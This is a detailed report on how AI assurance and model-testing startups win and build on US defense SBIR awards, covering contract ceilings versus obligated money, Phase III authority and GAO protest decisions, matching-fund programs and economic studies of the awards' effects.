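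NSF award 2505703, which FindGrants lists at up to $305,000, supports a cloud platform for testing and improving the robustness of AI models. The platform uses a model's internals to construct attacks when developers can examine them. Otherwise, it tries to estimate robustness from inputs and outputs alone, by studying the geometry of the model's responses. It would then retrain the model for both accuracy and robustness, which can conflict. The same product could serve hospitals, transport companies and the military.

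#### Phase I and no further

The Navy topic that funded CalypsoAI offers the best examples of projects that stopped. At least three firms began Phase I on 21 November 2019 and finished on 20 April 2020:

| Firm | Phase I amount | Proposed work | Phase II on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalypsoAI | $149,855 | Testing and certifying models before deployment | None |
| Aesthetic Integration | $147,312 | Proving mathematically how models behave | None |
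| Li Creative Technologies | $149,565 | Making AI more trustworthy | None |

Goldman Sachs was already using Aesthetic Integration's software, Imandra, to verify complex trading algorithms, and the company wanted to apply the same methods to neural networks for the Navy, according to Inknowvation's *Advances in automated reasoning for rigorous analysis of ML/AI algorithms with Imandra*. That record was last updated in July 2021, 15 months after Phase I ended. Inknowvation's record of the Li Creative project, *Trust Artificial Intelligence*, was updated in May 2023 and still lists only Phase I. The Navy's median gap between phases was about a month, so both projects had probably ended by the time their records were updated.

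When three firms stop at the same point, the cause may lie with the Navy as much as with their technology. The office behind the topic might have lost its budget or changed its plans. CalypsoAI's success with the Air Force shows that a firm whose work with one service ends can still find a customer in another.

Enabled Intelligence won a $74,895 Air Force Phase I award to adapt its model-testing platform to military data. Much like the drone firm, it gave the example of a model that detects aircraft well in ordinary tests but might fail over snow, on a new Russian fighter or against camouflage. Inknowvation's *Software platform for testing AI models in real-world defense environments* lists no Phase II amount, but the entry dates from February 2024 and has some details in the wrong fields, so a later award is possible.

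Intelligent Artifacts used an Air Force Phase I award to start preparing machine-learning software for DO-178C, the main safety standard for aircraft software. The company says its method traces each prediction back to the data behind it. The award paid for outside review and a certification plan, leaving most of the certification work for later.

### How the cases compare

The table uses the earliest relevant award known for each firm. A dash marks a detail missing from the award records and announcements.

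| Firm | Earliest award | Age and private funding then | Route | Time between awards | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalypsoAI | November 2019, Navy | Under 2 years old; before Paladin invested | Phase I to Phase II, twice | 8 months from start to start, both times | None announced |
| HiddenLayer | By September 2023, Air Force | At most 18 months old; had probably raised a $6 million seed round | Direct to Phase II, then STTR Phase II | Under 5 months between the two | None announced |
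| Jaxon | April 2021, Air Force | – | Phase I, II and III | Over 4.5 years from Phase I to Phase III | $1.54 million |
| Striveworks | Announced January 2026, Army | Already a defense supplier | Prize competition, then Phase II | – | None announced |
| Arize AI | Announced August 2025, Air Force | – | Direct to Phase II | One known award | None announced |
| ResilienX | June 2026, Air Force | – | Phase I | One known award | Too early |
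| ObjectSecurity | 2020, Navy | Long-established federal supplier | Separate Phase I projects | About 5 years to the NIST award | None announced |
| Enabled Intelligence | Early 2023, Air Force | Already had commercial clients | Phase I | No later award on record | None announced |
| Aesthetic Integration | November 2019, Navy | Already had a large commercial client | Phase I | No later award on record | None announced |

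CalypsoAI comes closest to the route a new founder might imagine. It won small awards while young, attracted a large investor, and used a much bigger Phase II award to develop its product. HiddenLayer and Striveworks started with more, including investors' money or an existing military customer. These histories cannot establish whether the awards caused any of the later growth.

### Contract vehicles and money received

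Some of the largest numbers in these firms' announcements are ceilings on contract vehicles, not revenue. A contract vehicle is an agreement that sets terms for future orders, and its ceiling is the most the agency can spend through it. The agency usually commits money only when it places an order, and if several firms share the vehicle, they may have to compete for each order.

| Arrangement | Headline ceiling | Who can share it | Money on public record |
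|---|---|---|---|
| CalypsoAI's Navy ordering agreement | None | CalypsoAI | $149,855 in five years |
| Pentagon AI testing agreement | $249 million | 79 vendors and their partners | No figure for CalypsoAI |
| SHIELD | $151 billion | More than 2,370 companies | $500 for HiddenLayer by May 2026 |
| Striveworks software agreement | $70 million | Striveworks | $0 on 15 January 2026 |

SHIELD is the most extreme example. The Missile Defense Agency received 2,463 offers for it and accepted 1,014 in the first round. The agency committed no money on the basic contract, according to the Department of War's *Contracts For Dec. 2, 2025* (2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the agency planned to finish choosing firms before asking any of them to bid on actual work.

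HiddenLayer credited its place to its record on earlier federal projects. That record may have helped, but the agency rejected few bidders. By January 2026, 2,374 companies had places, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Rejected Few Golden Dome Bidders in Making 2,400 Awards* (2026). If each company made one offer, about 96 percent of offers succeeded. The $500 that HiddenLayer has on record from the agency is probably a token payment under the contract. A place still has some value, because only firms with one can bid directly on the orders.

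In March 2022, CalypsoAI announced that it would work with Noblis, a nonprofit contractor, and another firm, i3, under the Pentagon's testing agreement, which had a $249 million ceiling, according to Paladin Capital Group's *Paladin Portfolio Company CalypsoAI to Support $249 Million-Ceiling Joint Artificial Intelligence Center* (2022). The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) said it had signed agreements with 79 vendors, each worth up to $15 million. If the full $249 million had been divided equally, each vendor would have received about $3.2 million, and Noblis would have had to share its portion with its partners. CalypsoAI said it also joined Noblis on a second Pentagon agreement, for preparing data for AI.

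Striveworks has a stronger position because it is the only vendor on its agreement with the Army. The Army signed the two-year agreement for licenses to the company's Chariot platform in January 2026, after receiving one bid. HigherGov's *W56KGU26DA001* (2026) lists no money committed, but the entry dates from the day after the agreement began, so the Army may have placed orders since then.

In April, Striveworks (2026) described the agreement as a $70 million contract that would give up to 950,000 defense personnel access to its technology. If the Army spends the full amount, that is about $74 per eligible person over two years. OrangeSlices AI's *DoW awards $70M IDIQ to AIOps leader Striveworks to Scale AI Deployments* (2026) reprints the announcement alongside contract data showing an initial commitment of zero. The agreement is unlikely to have resulted from the Army Phase II award, because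 it covers Striveworks' existing platform and came within a week of the company's SBIR announcement.

"Awardable" status in Tradewinds is further from revenue than any of these agreements. A company submits a video about its product, and the Pentagon assesses it. If the product passes, government buyers can watch the video and negotiate a purchase without starting a new competition. This can save a willing buyer time, but the buyer still needs a budget.

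An investor or founder reading such an announcement should look up the contract number and find the amount obligated, which is the money the government has legally committed. The date matters too, because a new agreement can have no orders one month and a large one the next.

### Which AI systems the awards cover

The early awards mostly concerned classifiers and other predictive models. CalypsoAI tested models that read radar images, Enabled Intelligence tested aircraft detectors, and the Buffalo researchers wanted to protect models such as those used for image classification and fraud detection. The usual concern was that an attack or an unfamiliar setting would make a model give the wrong answer.

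Language models became a more common subject of awards in 2025. Arize evaluates a chatbot, Jaxon adds guardrails to language models, and ObjectSecurity studies how to explain and moderate the models' output. Work on monitoring older kinds of models also continues, for example under the ResilienX award.

There is much less evidence of awards for work on the most advanced models. HiddenLayer helps protect a leading model developer with more than 700 million weekly users and sells security for AI agents that write code, but this is commercial work. None of the awards described here pays a firm to find out whether a frontier model has dangerous capabilities or would deceive its developers. DARPA comes closer with its 2026 topic on AI agents in a market, in which it asks firms to look for deception between agents. A startup that offers this kind of testing has few past winners to copy.

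### Limits of the evidence

These cases overrepresent success because firms announce awards but seldom announce rejections. According to the U.S. Army, one of its open topics on AI drew 420 proposals and led to nearly $6 million in Phase I contracts of up to $150,000 each. If every winner received the maximum, about 40 proposals won and 380 lost. The losing firms may have had similar products, but public sources rarely mention them.

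Press releases also make awards sound more distinctive than they were. HiddenLayer, Arize and Jaxon all used nearly the same paragraph about how AFWERX had made its program faster and more open. That paragraph is evidence that they won AFWERX awards, but it doesn't show that the Air Force singled out their technology for praise. None of the three announcements includes test results that would let an outsider judge whether the product worked.

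Contract records are better evidence of amounts and dates, but they have gaps. Some records of CalypsoAI's second Air Force project use the name Future Tense LLC, so a search for one name could miss work recorded under another. The records also end at different times, so a missing Phase II is stronger evidence that none was awarded for a 2019 project than for a 2023 one. Phase III purchases are even harder to find because an agency may buy a product without labeling the purchase as a continuation of SBIR work.

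## From Phase II prototype to a funded Pentagon program

A firm that does well in Phase II ends it with a working prototype and a user who wants to keep it, but no more money from the award. The gap between that point and the first sizeable purchase or investment is called the valley of death. According to *SBIR and STTR Reauthorization and the Future of Small Business Innovation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, the programs expose firms to this gap because they don't fund Phase III.

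### How the gap opens

When the Phase II contract ends, the drone firm loses the income that paid its engineers to keep the monitor running, even if the monitor works and the squadron's analysts rely on it.

A research office that likes the monitor generally can't use its own funds to equip twenty squadrons, because Congress divides defense money into separate appropriations for different kinds of spending. Research, development, test and evaluation money pays for building and testing something new. Procurement money pays for finished equipment in quantity. Operation and maintenance money covers running costs, including many software subscriptions.

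An office with the right kind of money also has to want the product. This is usually a program office, which manages a system such as a drone or the software that processes its video. The analysts can recommend the monitor, but the program office has already planned its budget and would have to cut something else to pay for it.

To keep buying the monitor each year, the office needs to get it into the Program Objective Memorandum (POM), its service's multi-year spending plan. The monitor competes for that funding with aircraft, spare parts and everything else the service wants. If it is included, it will probably be as part of an existing program of record, since few small software products get their own budget line.

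Many prototypes also need more development before anyone can buy them. Defense officials rate technologies on a readiness scale from 1 (an idea) to 9 (a product that has worked in real use). The National Academies cite an estimate that moving a component from level 3 to level 6 takes about $20 million and five years, far more than one Phase II award provides. Software like the monitor should usually cost less because it needs no factory, but the firm still has to test it on real military systems.

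### A timeline for a Phase II that ends in June 2027

Suppose the Phase II contract ends on 30 June 2027. The budget for fiscal year 2028 should already be before Congress by then, so the program office would have to seek funding for fiscal year 2029. The table follows the Pentagon's usual calendar, but actual dates often slip.

| Step | Office acts before Phase II ends | Office waits for the final results |
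|---|---|---|
| Program office asks its service for the money | Early 2027 | Early 2028 |
| Service submits its spending plan | Summer 2027 | Summer 2028 |
| Pentagon leaders review the plan | Autumn 2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| President sends the budget to Congress | February 2028 | February 2029 |
| Fiscal year begins | 1 October 2028 | 1 October 2029 |
| Money arrives if Congress is five months late | March 2029 | March 2030 |
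| Months since Phase II ended | 15–20 | 27–32 |

The table includes time for a late budget because the Pentagon generally can't start new programs under a continuing resolution. The hypothetical startup spends $80,000 a month, so the earlier route would cost it $1.2 million to $1.6 million and the later one $2.2 million to $2.6 million. Even then, the program office would have to negotiate a contract.

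The firm therefore must look for a buyer before its final demonstration. In a 24-month Phase II, it would need a program office's support by about month 18.

Smaller amounts of money can come sooner. A squadron might pay for a subscription from this year's operation and maintenance money, or a program office might have a research budget broad enough to cover the monitor. But neither purchase would commit the Air Force to pay again the following year.

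Congress tried to connect SBIR to the budget calendar in the *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act* (2026). The Defense Department must now consider promising SBIR projects while it develops its budget requests, and give firms direct access to the offices that might buy their technology. This may help the drone firm get a meeting in time, but it doesn't require the program office to ask for money.

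### What Phase III authority allows

A contracting officer can award Phase III work directly to a firm because the Phase I and II competitions already satisfy the legal requirement to compete, according to *Digital Force Technologies, Inc* (2025) by the law firm Covington. There is no limit on the number or value of Phase III awards a firm can receive.

The National Academies list several other advantages. Any federal agency can make the award, so the Army could buy the drone monitor even though the Air Force paid for the prototype. The firm remains eligible even if it has outgrown the size limit for small businesses or years have passed since its Phase II. The award can pay for research, production, services or a mixture.

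#### What GAO settled in Digital Force

A company that wants the work can protest to GAO. In GAO's *Digital Force Technologies, Inc* (2025), the dispute was over how much of a purchase has to come from earlier SBIR work.

The Air Force wanted a portable security system to protect troops at remote sites and planned to buy it from a company called Clear Align without a competition. Clear Align's thermal camera drew on two old SBIR projects and made up 32 percent of the cost of each system. Much of the rest was ordinary commercial equipment, including a laptop, a tablet, radios and a mast.

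The protester, Digital Force, had sold the Air Force an earlier system. It argued that the Air Force had written its requirement without reference to any SBIR project, and that one camera could not justify buying a whole system without competition. GAO rejected both arguments on 19 May 2025. It held that the work an agency buys must derive from, extend or complete an SBIR project, but the agency's description of its need does not have to. It also held that a single component can be enough if it is reasonably related to the purpose of the whole system.

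Digital Force had warned that a large contractor could buy the rights to the camera, install it on a transport aircraft and claim an order for the whole fleet. GAO replied that the security system differed because surveillance was part of its purpose, but did not say how minor a component would have to be to fail the test.

The decision also matters to anyone who buys a startup. Computer Optics had done the original SBIR work, and Clear Align bought its assets and intellectual property in 2013. GAO accepted Clear Align as the successor. F5, which bought CalypsoAI, could presumably make a similar claim for products derived from CalypsoAI's Air Force projects, if the sale transferred the relevant assets.

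GAO followed the same reasoning six months later in *Bode Cellmark Forensics, Inc. d/b/a Bode Technology* (2025). Immigration and Customs Enforcement had given SNA International a $28.5 million Phase III award for rapid DNA testing. SNA had developed software and a support center under SBIR. Bode objected that most of the money would buy commercial machines and test kits, but GAO answered that the statute contains no price test.

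These decisions help AI assurance firms because their tools are often useful only as part of a larger system. The Air Force could buy computers, vision software and the drone monitor in one Phase III contract if the monitor were important enough to the system's purpose. A weak connection would still risk a protest, and the Court of Federal Claims, which also hears such disputes, does not have to follow GAO's decisions.

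#### When an agency can buy from someone else

Phase III authority helps a firm much less when its customer wants a different product. G2 Ops, a Virginia company, had held a Phase III contract with the Naval Sea Systems Command since 2021, supplying tools for modeling cybersecurity risks and supporting the command's cloud computing. When the command moved to a new cloud, Microsoft received the migration work without a competition, in an order worth an estimated $64.6 million.

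G2 Ops argued that the move would copy its technology and that it should have received the work. GAO held in *G2 Ops, Inc* (2026) that an agency must favor the original firm only when the agency seeks the specific technology that the firm developed under SBIR. Navy officials stated that the new cloud used none of that technology, and GAO found that G2 Ops had not shown otherwise.

SBIR data rights have a similar limit. They also cover Phase III work, so the Air Force generally could not give the drone firm's source code to a competitor to finish the job, but it could pay that competitor to write another monitor from scratch. The firm's stronger protection may be the time a rival would need to match a monitor already tested on years of the squadron's footage.

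#### Why contracting officers hesitate

Sims said in the May 2026 briefing reported by Autonomy Global that contracting officers have often been unfamiliar with Phase III authority or reluctant to use it. The security system dispute suggests that they may be reluctant because a protest can cause long delays and, unlike a protest of an ordinary competition, require them to defend an unfamiliar authority. The Air Force began asking companies about the system in September 2023 and chose the Phase III route in August 2024. It canceled its first two solicitations after a protest, and it had still not made an award when GAO resolved a second protest in May 2025, 20 months after its first inquiries.

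The 2026 law requires training for contracting officers on Phase III awards and their data rights. Sims expected the Pentagon's course to be available to government and industry by 2027. The Small Business Administration's procurement representatives must also promote Phase III awards, and the agency has until April 2027 to revise its directives accordingly.

A firm can make the officer's job easier by documenting how it developed its product. The Air Force asked Clear Align to identify each component that came from SBIR, name the earlier award, explain how the two were connected and supply any test records. The drone firm should compile the same information during Phase II, while the engineers who know which parts of the code the award paid for still work there.

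### Matched money to bridge the gap

The Air Force and Space Force can extend a Phase II with more SBIR money if another source also contributes funding. They have two established schemes for this, the smaller TACFI and the larger STRATFI, according to AFWERX's *Frequently Asked Questions Program Year 2026 STRATFI/TACFI Program*. Congress added the Strategic Breakthrough Award, which other agencies can also use.

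| | TACFI | STRATFI | Strategic Breakthrough Award at the Defense Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIR money | $375,000–$2 million | $3 million–$15 million | Up to $30 million by law, but $15 million in the department's May 2026 briefing |
| Longest project | 24 months | 48 months | 48 months |
| Match | One dollar for each SBIR dollar, from either government or private sources | Government and private money, on terms set in each notice | At least one dollar for each SBIR dollar, with at least 20 percent of the match from new defense money |
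| Support needed | A colonel or civilian equivalent | The head or deputy head of a major organization | A program acquisition executive or higher official, who commits to a place in the POM |

AFWERX's *Sequential Opportunities* lists rules that apply to all three. The Phase II must have run for at least 90 days and, if finished, must have ended within the past two years. The drone firm could therefore apply until about the end of June 2029. A government official must submit the application, so a firm without a committed customer cannot apply.

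A Phase II project that has already received a second, "sequential" award is ineligible. A firm that accepts a small TACFI could therefore lose its chance of a much larger award for the same project. It should ask AFWERX about this before its customer applies.

The support must come from senior people. TACFI signatories must hold the rank of colonel or the civilian grade GS-15, according to AFWERX's *PY26 STRATFI TACFI FAQs*. A STRATFI customer must be an organization such as a program executive office, which oversees a group of related programs, and its head or deputy must sign.

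AFWERX's *PY26.2 TACFI Notice of Opportunity* (2026) also requires the customer to explain how it plans to buy the product in Phase III and to find contracting staff willing to award the TACFI within 90 days. The Air Force planned to review applications in its focus areas first and did not guarantee that it would read the others. The focus areas largely match its cohort priorities and don't include AI assurance, so the drone firm would again have to tie its monitor to small drones or battle management.

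STRATFI projects can be much larger than their SBIR contribution. In August 2026, SpaceWERX and its partners chose 11 companies for projects worth a combined $562.5 million, including $245 million from private investors (Bennet, 2026, *SpaceWERX Announces 2026.1 STRATFI Initiative Awardees*). The average was about $51 million per company. Even if all 11 received the maximum $15 million in SBIR money, other sources would have supplied almost $400 million of the total. Most of the winners build space hardware, and the closest to AI assurance is probably Method Security, a cybersecurity company.

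#### A worked TACFI match

Suppose the drone firm seeks $1.2 million from TACFI, enough to pay its staff for the 15 months until fiscal year 2029. It must choose either government or private matching funds, because AFWERX's *PY26.2 TACFI Program Matching Funds Guidance* (2026) forbids combining them.

For a government match, the program office could contribute $1.2 million of its own money, which must be available when the Air Force makes the award. A related Phase III contract can also count if the agency committed the money in the six months before the application.

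For a private match, the firm must have the cash before the award. An investment can count if the firm received it after Phase II began and within the 24 months before the application. AFWERX does not accept the founders' own money, ordinary loans, donated services or sales of an existing product. It can accept advance orders for a more developed version.

If an investor puts $1.5 million into the firm and later signs a contract to sell it $300,000 of cloud computing, AFWERX would count only the net $1.2 million, which is just enough for a one-to-one match.

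However, AFWERX also states that its contribution may not exceed 50 percent of the private matching money received so far, unless a division chief grants an exemption. Under that rule, $1.2 million from the investor would support only $600,000 of SBIR money, and the firm would need a net $2.4 million to receive the full amount. The two rules are hard to reconcile, and the 50 percent limit may be left over from an older matching ratio. The firm should get a written answer from AFWERX before it agrees on terms with the investor.

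#### The limits on Strategic Breakthrough Awards

Sims told companies that a Strategic Breakthrough contract could be worth at most $30 million in total, with no more than $15 million coming from SBIR. But the law lets an agency award up to $30 million from its "strategic breakthrough allocation", all of it SBIR money, and requires the firm to match that amount from other sources. A project at the legal maximum would therefore have at least $60 million.

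The $30 million is a maximum, so the department may stop at $15 million. A firm should plan on that amount until a defense call offers more.

For a $15 million award, the firm would need another $15 million to match it. At least $3 million of the match would have to be new Defense Department money from outside Phases I and II, and private investors could supply the other $12 million. For a $30 million award, the department would have to provide at least $6 million of the match, and investors could supply up to $24 million.

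The matching money must be new and must result from the award. An investment made a year earlier might count toward TACFI but would not count here. Investors would probably promise money on condition that the agency makes the award.

The law caps an agency's total spending on Strategic Breakthrough Awards at 0.5 percent of its extramural research budget, and the money comes out of the agency's SBIR share. The Congressional Research Service instead describes the cap as 0.5 percent of the agency's SBIR funds.

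The Defense Department's $3.1 billion a year for SBIR and STTR shows how much this matters. If the two set-asides equal 3.65 percent of its extramural budget, that budget is about $85 billion:

- Half a percent of $85 billion is about $425 million, enough for 14 awards of $30 million or 28 of $15 million.
- Half a percent of the SBIR share alone, which would be about $2.7 billion, is less than $14 million and would not pay for one $15 million award.

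Senator Joni Ernst's *INNOVATE Act Section by Section*, a summary of an earlier bill, describes a set-aside of 0.25 percent of the SBIR budget, which may have caused the confusion. If the department spent all of the larger sum, $425 million, almost 16 percent of its SBIR money would go to a few dozen companies at most, leaving less for other applicants.

The firm must already have won a Phase II award. The text of the law does not support Crowell & Moring's advice to clients that a Phase I award is enough. The commitment to a place in the POM is the harder condition to meet, because a senior official must already have decided to plan for the product. The award can keep a firm in business while it waits for that budget, but it does little for a firm whose only supporter is a squadron analyst.

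### What the transition figures count

AFWERX achieved 438 Phase III transitions worth $8.1 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to Clouse. The average was $18.5 million, but the median Phase III award in public data was about $1.5 million when the National Academies studied 2012 to 2020. If all 438 transitions had been that size, they would have totaled about $660 million, or 8 percent of the reported amount. A small number of very large contracts probably account for most of the rest.

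Clouse does not define a transition or explain how AFWERX values one. The $8.1 billion could include contract ceilings as well as money the government has committed. It could also include commercial equipment sold alongside an SBIR component, as in the security system case, and sales by companies that are no longer small. The Air Force originally planned to offer the security system contract to Anduril, a large defense company, under Phase III.

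The National Academies report that from 2012 to 2020, the Defense Department spent $13.5 billion on Phase I and Phase II awards and gave the same firms $59.2 billion in other contracts, or about $4.39 for every SBIR and STTR dollar. They warn that this ratio is not a return on investment, because the $59.2 billion is further government spending. SBTC, a trade group for small technology companies, nevertheless cites it as evidence of "outsize commercialization returns".

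The ratio also counts a firm's contracts for work unrelated to its SBIR technology. If the drone firm won $1 million from SBIR for its monitor and $4 million to maintain an unrelated database, the full $4 million would count. But the committee could not see classified contracts and had incomplete data on subcontracts. The ratio would also miss an SBIR technology that reached the military after a larger company bought the firm.

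The committee does not show how the $59.2 billion was divided. The average is $10 million for each of the 5,919 firms in the study, but 37 percent of them received no other federal funding that the committee counted. Among those that did win other defense money, 85 percent did research and only 15 percent won procurement contracts. The firms with procurement contracts make up roughly 5 to 9 percent of all the award-winning firms. More research contracts can keep a startup in business, but they don't show that soldiers or analysts are using its product.

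The 2026 law may improve the data. It requires the federal contract database to identify Phase III contracts and subcontracts, and contracting officers to enter the number of the earlier SBIR award. Researchers could then follow a technology from its first award to its purchase, at least where officials fill in the fields correctly.

### Whether assurance tools cross less easily

Neither set of figures separates assurance tools from drones or sensors, so any comparison has to rest on how the military buys them.

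A drone can have its own line in the budget, with a planned number of aircraft and an office responsible for buying them, but an assurance tool usually serves someone else's system. If the tool monitors a vision model, for example, the office responsible for the model would have to pay for the monitor out of the model's budget and delay other improvements. That office may already be wary of what the monitor could reveal.

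That office has a stronger reason to pay if it can't field its system without test evidence, as with the planning software in the Air Force's runtime assurance topic. Without such a requirement, a busy program manager can treat the monitor as optional. If officials relax the requirement so they can field AI sooner, the firm may lose its customer.

A company whose tool supports another system can also lose work when the customer replaces that system. G2 Ops helped secure and support the Navy's old cloud but had no right to the work of migrating to the new one. An assurance firm faces the same risk whenever its customer changes AI models.

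The DNA testing contract is counterevidence, because SNA's software and support center were enough to justify a direct award that also covered machines and supplies made by others. A monitor that many units need in order to use a vision model might attract spending in the same way. Software also avoids some of the costs that CSIS associates with moving from prototype to production, such as building manufacturing capacity and a supply chain. Jaxon's $1.54 million Phase III contract for guardrails was about the median size, so assurance work can at least lead to a follow-on contract of typical size.

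An assurance tool will probably be harder than a drone to turn into a program of record. It may be easier to sell in small amounts, or as a component of a system that already has a budget.

The Pentagon's central testing offices look like uncertain buyers. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of major weapons, to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people. In 2022, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which signed the testing agreements with 79 vendors. The department moved the combined office under its research and engineering chief in August 2025.

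Both changes are more than a year old, so a firm should find out who controls the testing budget now. The cut probably reduces demand, because an oversight office with fewer people can examine fewer programs and ask for less evidence. Even a well-staffed testing office may only pay for an evaluation, leaving the program office to buy the tool for regular use.

### Other ways to reach a buyer

A startup can sell to a prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract for a drone or a battle management system. The prime's program is already in the budget, so the startup doesn't have to wait for a new budget line. The subcontract can count as Phase III, and in some cases as the government match for TACFI. But the prime would control the startup's access to the military user and might later build its own monitor.

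CSIS suggests that a firm serving a narrow group of government customers may do better to license or sell its technology to a larger company. An assurance firm with one good detection method and no sales staff might fit this description. Since a successor can inherit eligibility for Phase III, a firm with clear records of its SBIR work can offer a buyer that eligibility along with its technology.

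The Defense Department can also use an "other transaction" agreement, a contract that avoids many of the usual purchasing rules. If a firm wins a competition to build a prototype and completes the prototype successfully, the department can generally award it the production work without another competition. This route could suit a firm whose monitor has no connection to an earlier SBIR project. As with Phase III, the customer still needs money for the purchase.

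Commercial customers may be the quickest to reach, and they supplied far more of HiddenLayer's revenue than its Air Force awards did. They can also help fund a firm's military work. For example, if a company that inspects power lines by drone pre-ordered a better version of the monitor, developed through the SBIR project, AFWERX could accept that order as private matching money for TACFI. The customer would have to pay before the Air Force made the award.

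## Whether winning an award changes a firm's prospects

CalypsoAI and HiddenLayer both raised large sums from investors after winning Air Force awards, but they might have done so anyway. Reviewers try to choose strong firms, so winners should outperform rejected applicants even if the awards have no effect. To measure an award's effect, a researcher has to estimate how the same firm would have done without it.

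A contract that comes soon after an award may not be a result of it. Aevum, a company that designs drone-launched rockets, won a $50,000 Air Force Phase I award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract from the Air Force that September. Its Phase I study should have lasted three months, so the Air Force probably chose Aevum for the launch contract before the study was finished.

### Comparing firms on either side of the cutoff

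Economists can get closer to an answer by using an agency's own rankings. Suppose an agency runs 100 competitions, each with ten proposals and enough money for the top three. A researcher later counts the firms that raised venture capital:

| Group | Firms | Raised venture capital | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All winners | 300 | 75 | 25% |
| All losers | 700 | 56 | 8% |
| Third place, the last to win | 100 | 18 | 18% |
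| Fourth place, the first to lose | 100 | 12 | 12% |

Winners are 17 percentage points ahead of losers overall, but much of that gap may exist because better firms rank higher. Firms in third place, which won, and firms in fourth, which lost, should be nearly equal in quality, and a slightly larger budget would have funded both. The 6-point gap between them is therefore a better estimate of the award's effect.

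But few firms are that close to the cutoff. With 100 firms on each side, the 95 percent margin of error on the 6-point gap is about 10 points, so the true effect could be zero. Researchers therefore usually include firms farther from the cutoff, estimate how results change with rank, and look for a sudden jump between the last winner and the first loser. This method is called a regression discontinuity design.

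Comparing firms just above and just below the award cutoff fails if officials can move a favored firm above it. The comparison also measures the effect most reliably for borderline winners, and an award might do more or less for a firm that ranked first.

### Early studies of matched firms

*The Government as Venture Capitalist* (Lerner, 1999) compared SBIR winners from the program's first years with similar firms. Over a decade, the winners grew significantly faster and were more likely to attract venture capital. But the faster growth appeared only in regions with substantial venture capital activity, and was strongest in high-technology industries. Winning several awards did not improve a firm's performance further.

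Lerner matched firms on observable characteristics, but the agency's reviewers had read the proposals and may have recognized strengths that the matching missed. The regional pattern is also ambiguous. Awards may work best where investors are nearby, or the winners in those regions may have been stronger companies from the start.

Scott Wallsten's study, published a year later, was less favorable. He compared 367 winners with 90 rejected applicants from 1990 to 1992, according to slides by the economist Sabrina Howell for the National Academies. Wallsten found no measurable effect on employment and concluded that the awards displaced the firms' own research spending.

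More recent work gives some support to Wallsten on jobs. Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025), in *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs*, reviewed studies that used natural experiments, such as state programs that add money to federal awards. These studies generally found no significant effect on employment, but did find effects on innovation.

### Energy Department awards

Howell (2017) applied the cutoff method to SBIR applicants at the Department of Energy in *Financing Innovation*. The data covered more than 5,000 applicants, according to Research Money's *Using research findings to design a better SBIR for Canada*. The rankings ran from 1995 to 2013 and came from programs for renewable energy, energy efficiency and fossil fuels, according to the Department of Energy (2019).

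A Phase I award of about $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an early draft, put the rise at 9 percentage points, from 10 to 19 percent. According to the National Academies, winning also raised a firm's patent count, weighted by later citations, by at least 30 percent. Revenue and survival improved too.

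Howell found that the $1 million Phase II award had almost no measurable effect beyond a small increase in citation-weighted patents, according to *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's NBER summary of this research. Almost 40 percent of Phase I winners never applied for Phase II, and a disproportionate number of those had raised venture capital. Howell attributes this to the eligibility rules, which required a firm to keep its business strategy and barred firms mostly owned by investors.

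The Phase II result therefore comes from a group that many of the most attractive companies had already left. It is weak evidence about how a prototype award would have affected the firms that left.

According to slides by Howell (2017), these awards offered no prospect of a later government purchase. They also differ from defense awards in this respect, so they cannot show whether SBIR helps a startup gain a government customer.

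### Air Force open and conventional topics

*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on defense awards. It covers Phase I competitions from 2017 to 2019, when the Air Force began running open topics alongside conventional ones. One of the four authors worked for the Air Force, and Howell served as an unpaid Defense Department employee to do the research.

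The study's main sample has 2,283 firms that had never won an SBIR award, of which 1,227 applied to conventional topics and 1,056 to open ones. Several evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the available budget set the cutoff. Firms did not bunch just above the cutoff, as they might have if scores had been manipulated. Firms on either side also had similar records of funding, patents and defense contracts before they applied.

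The table gives their main estimates, using results up to January 2023. The effects are in percentage points.

| Later result | Share of all applicants | Effect of winning a conventional award | Effect of winning an open award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contract over $50,000, outside SBIR | 16.6% | −8.6 | +11.4 |
| Venture capital | 9.2% | −0.6 | +11.8 |
| Patent | 11.2% | −8.7 | +8.9 |
| Patent of above-median originality | 3.6% | −1.4 | +7.0 |
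| At least two SBIR awards | 3.1% | +9.3 | −0.7 |

If 100 borderline firms won open awards, about 12 more of them would raise venture capital than if they had all lost. For most winners, the award would not change whether they raise venture capital.

Winning a conventional award had no clear benefit except in helping firms win more SBIR awards. That effect was only weakly significant in the main sample, but in 14,743 conventional proposals from 2003 to 2016 it was 5.7 points and very unlikely to be due to chance. The earlier data also showed no gain in venture capital, patents or other defense contracts, so the weak results for conventional topics can't be due to open topics drawing away the best projects.

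The size of the open-topic advantage is much less certain than its direction. The 20-point difference between the two formats in later defense contracts has a 95 percent range of roughly 1 to 39 points. When Howell and colleagues used all 21,365 proposals in their data, the estimated effect of winning an open award fell to 7.4 points for defense contracts but stayed at about 11 points for venture capital.

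Winning a later defense contract is also a loose measure of success. The paper treats it as a sign that the military has adopted a firm's technology, but it links contracts to firms rather than products, so contracts for unrelated work count too.

#### Whether the format or the firms made the difference

Open topics attracted younger firms and more firms with venture backing, which could explain their better results. The study therefore also examined 507 firms that had applied to conventional topics before applying to an open one.

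Among these repeat applicants, winning an open award raised the chance of a later defense contract by 15.1 percentage points, after adjustments for age, size and technology. It also raised the chance of a highly original patent by 10.7 points, but had no clear effect on further SBIR awards. The estimated effect on venture capital investment was 5.6 points, which could have been due to chance. Open awards therefore seem to help established applicants win contracts, while the effect on investment may depend more on attracting startups that investors want.

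Another test compared broad and narrow conventional topics. The effect of winning on the chance of a patent was 7.4 points higher for broad topics, but the effect on venture capital did not clearly differ between the two.

Unobserved differences between applicants may still explain part of the open-topic advantage in defense contracts and venture capital. Under the study's most pessimistic assumptions, they would account for a little over half of it.

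AFWERX has replaced most open topics with focused ones. The closest match to these in the data may be broad conventional topics, so a firm applying now can't count on the full open-topic effect.

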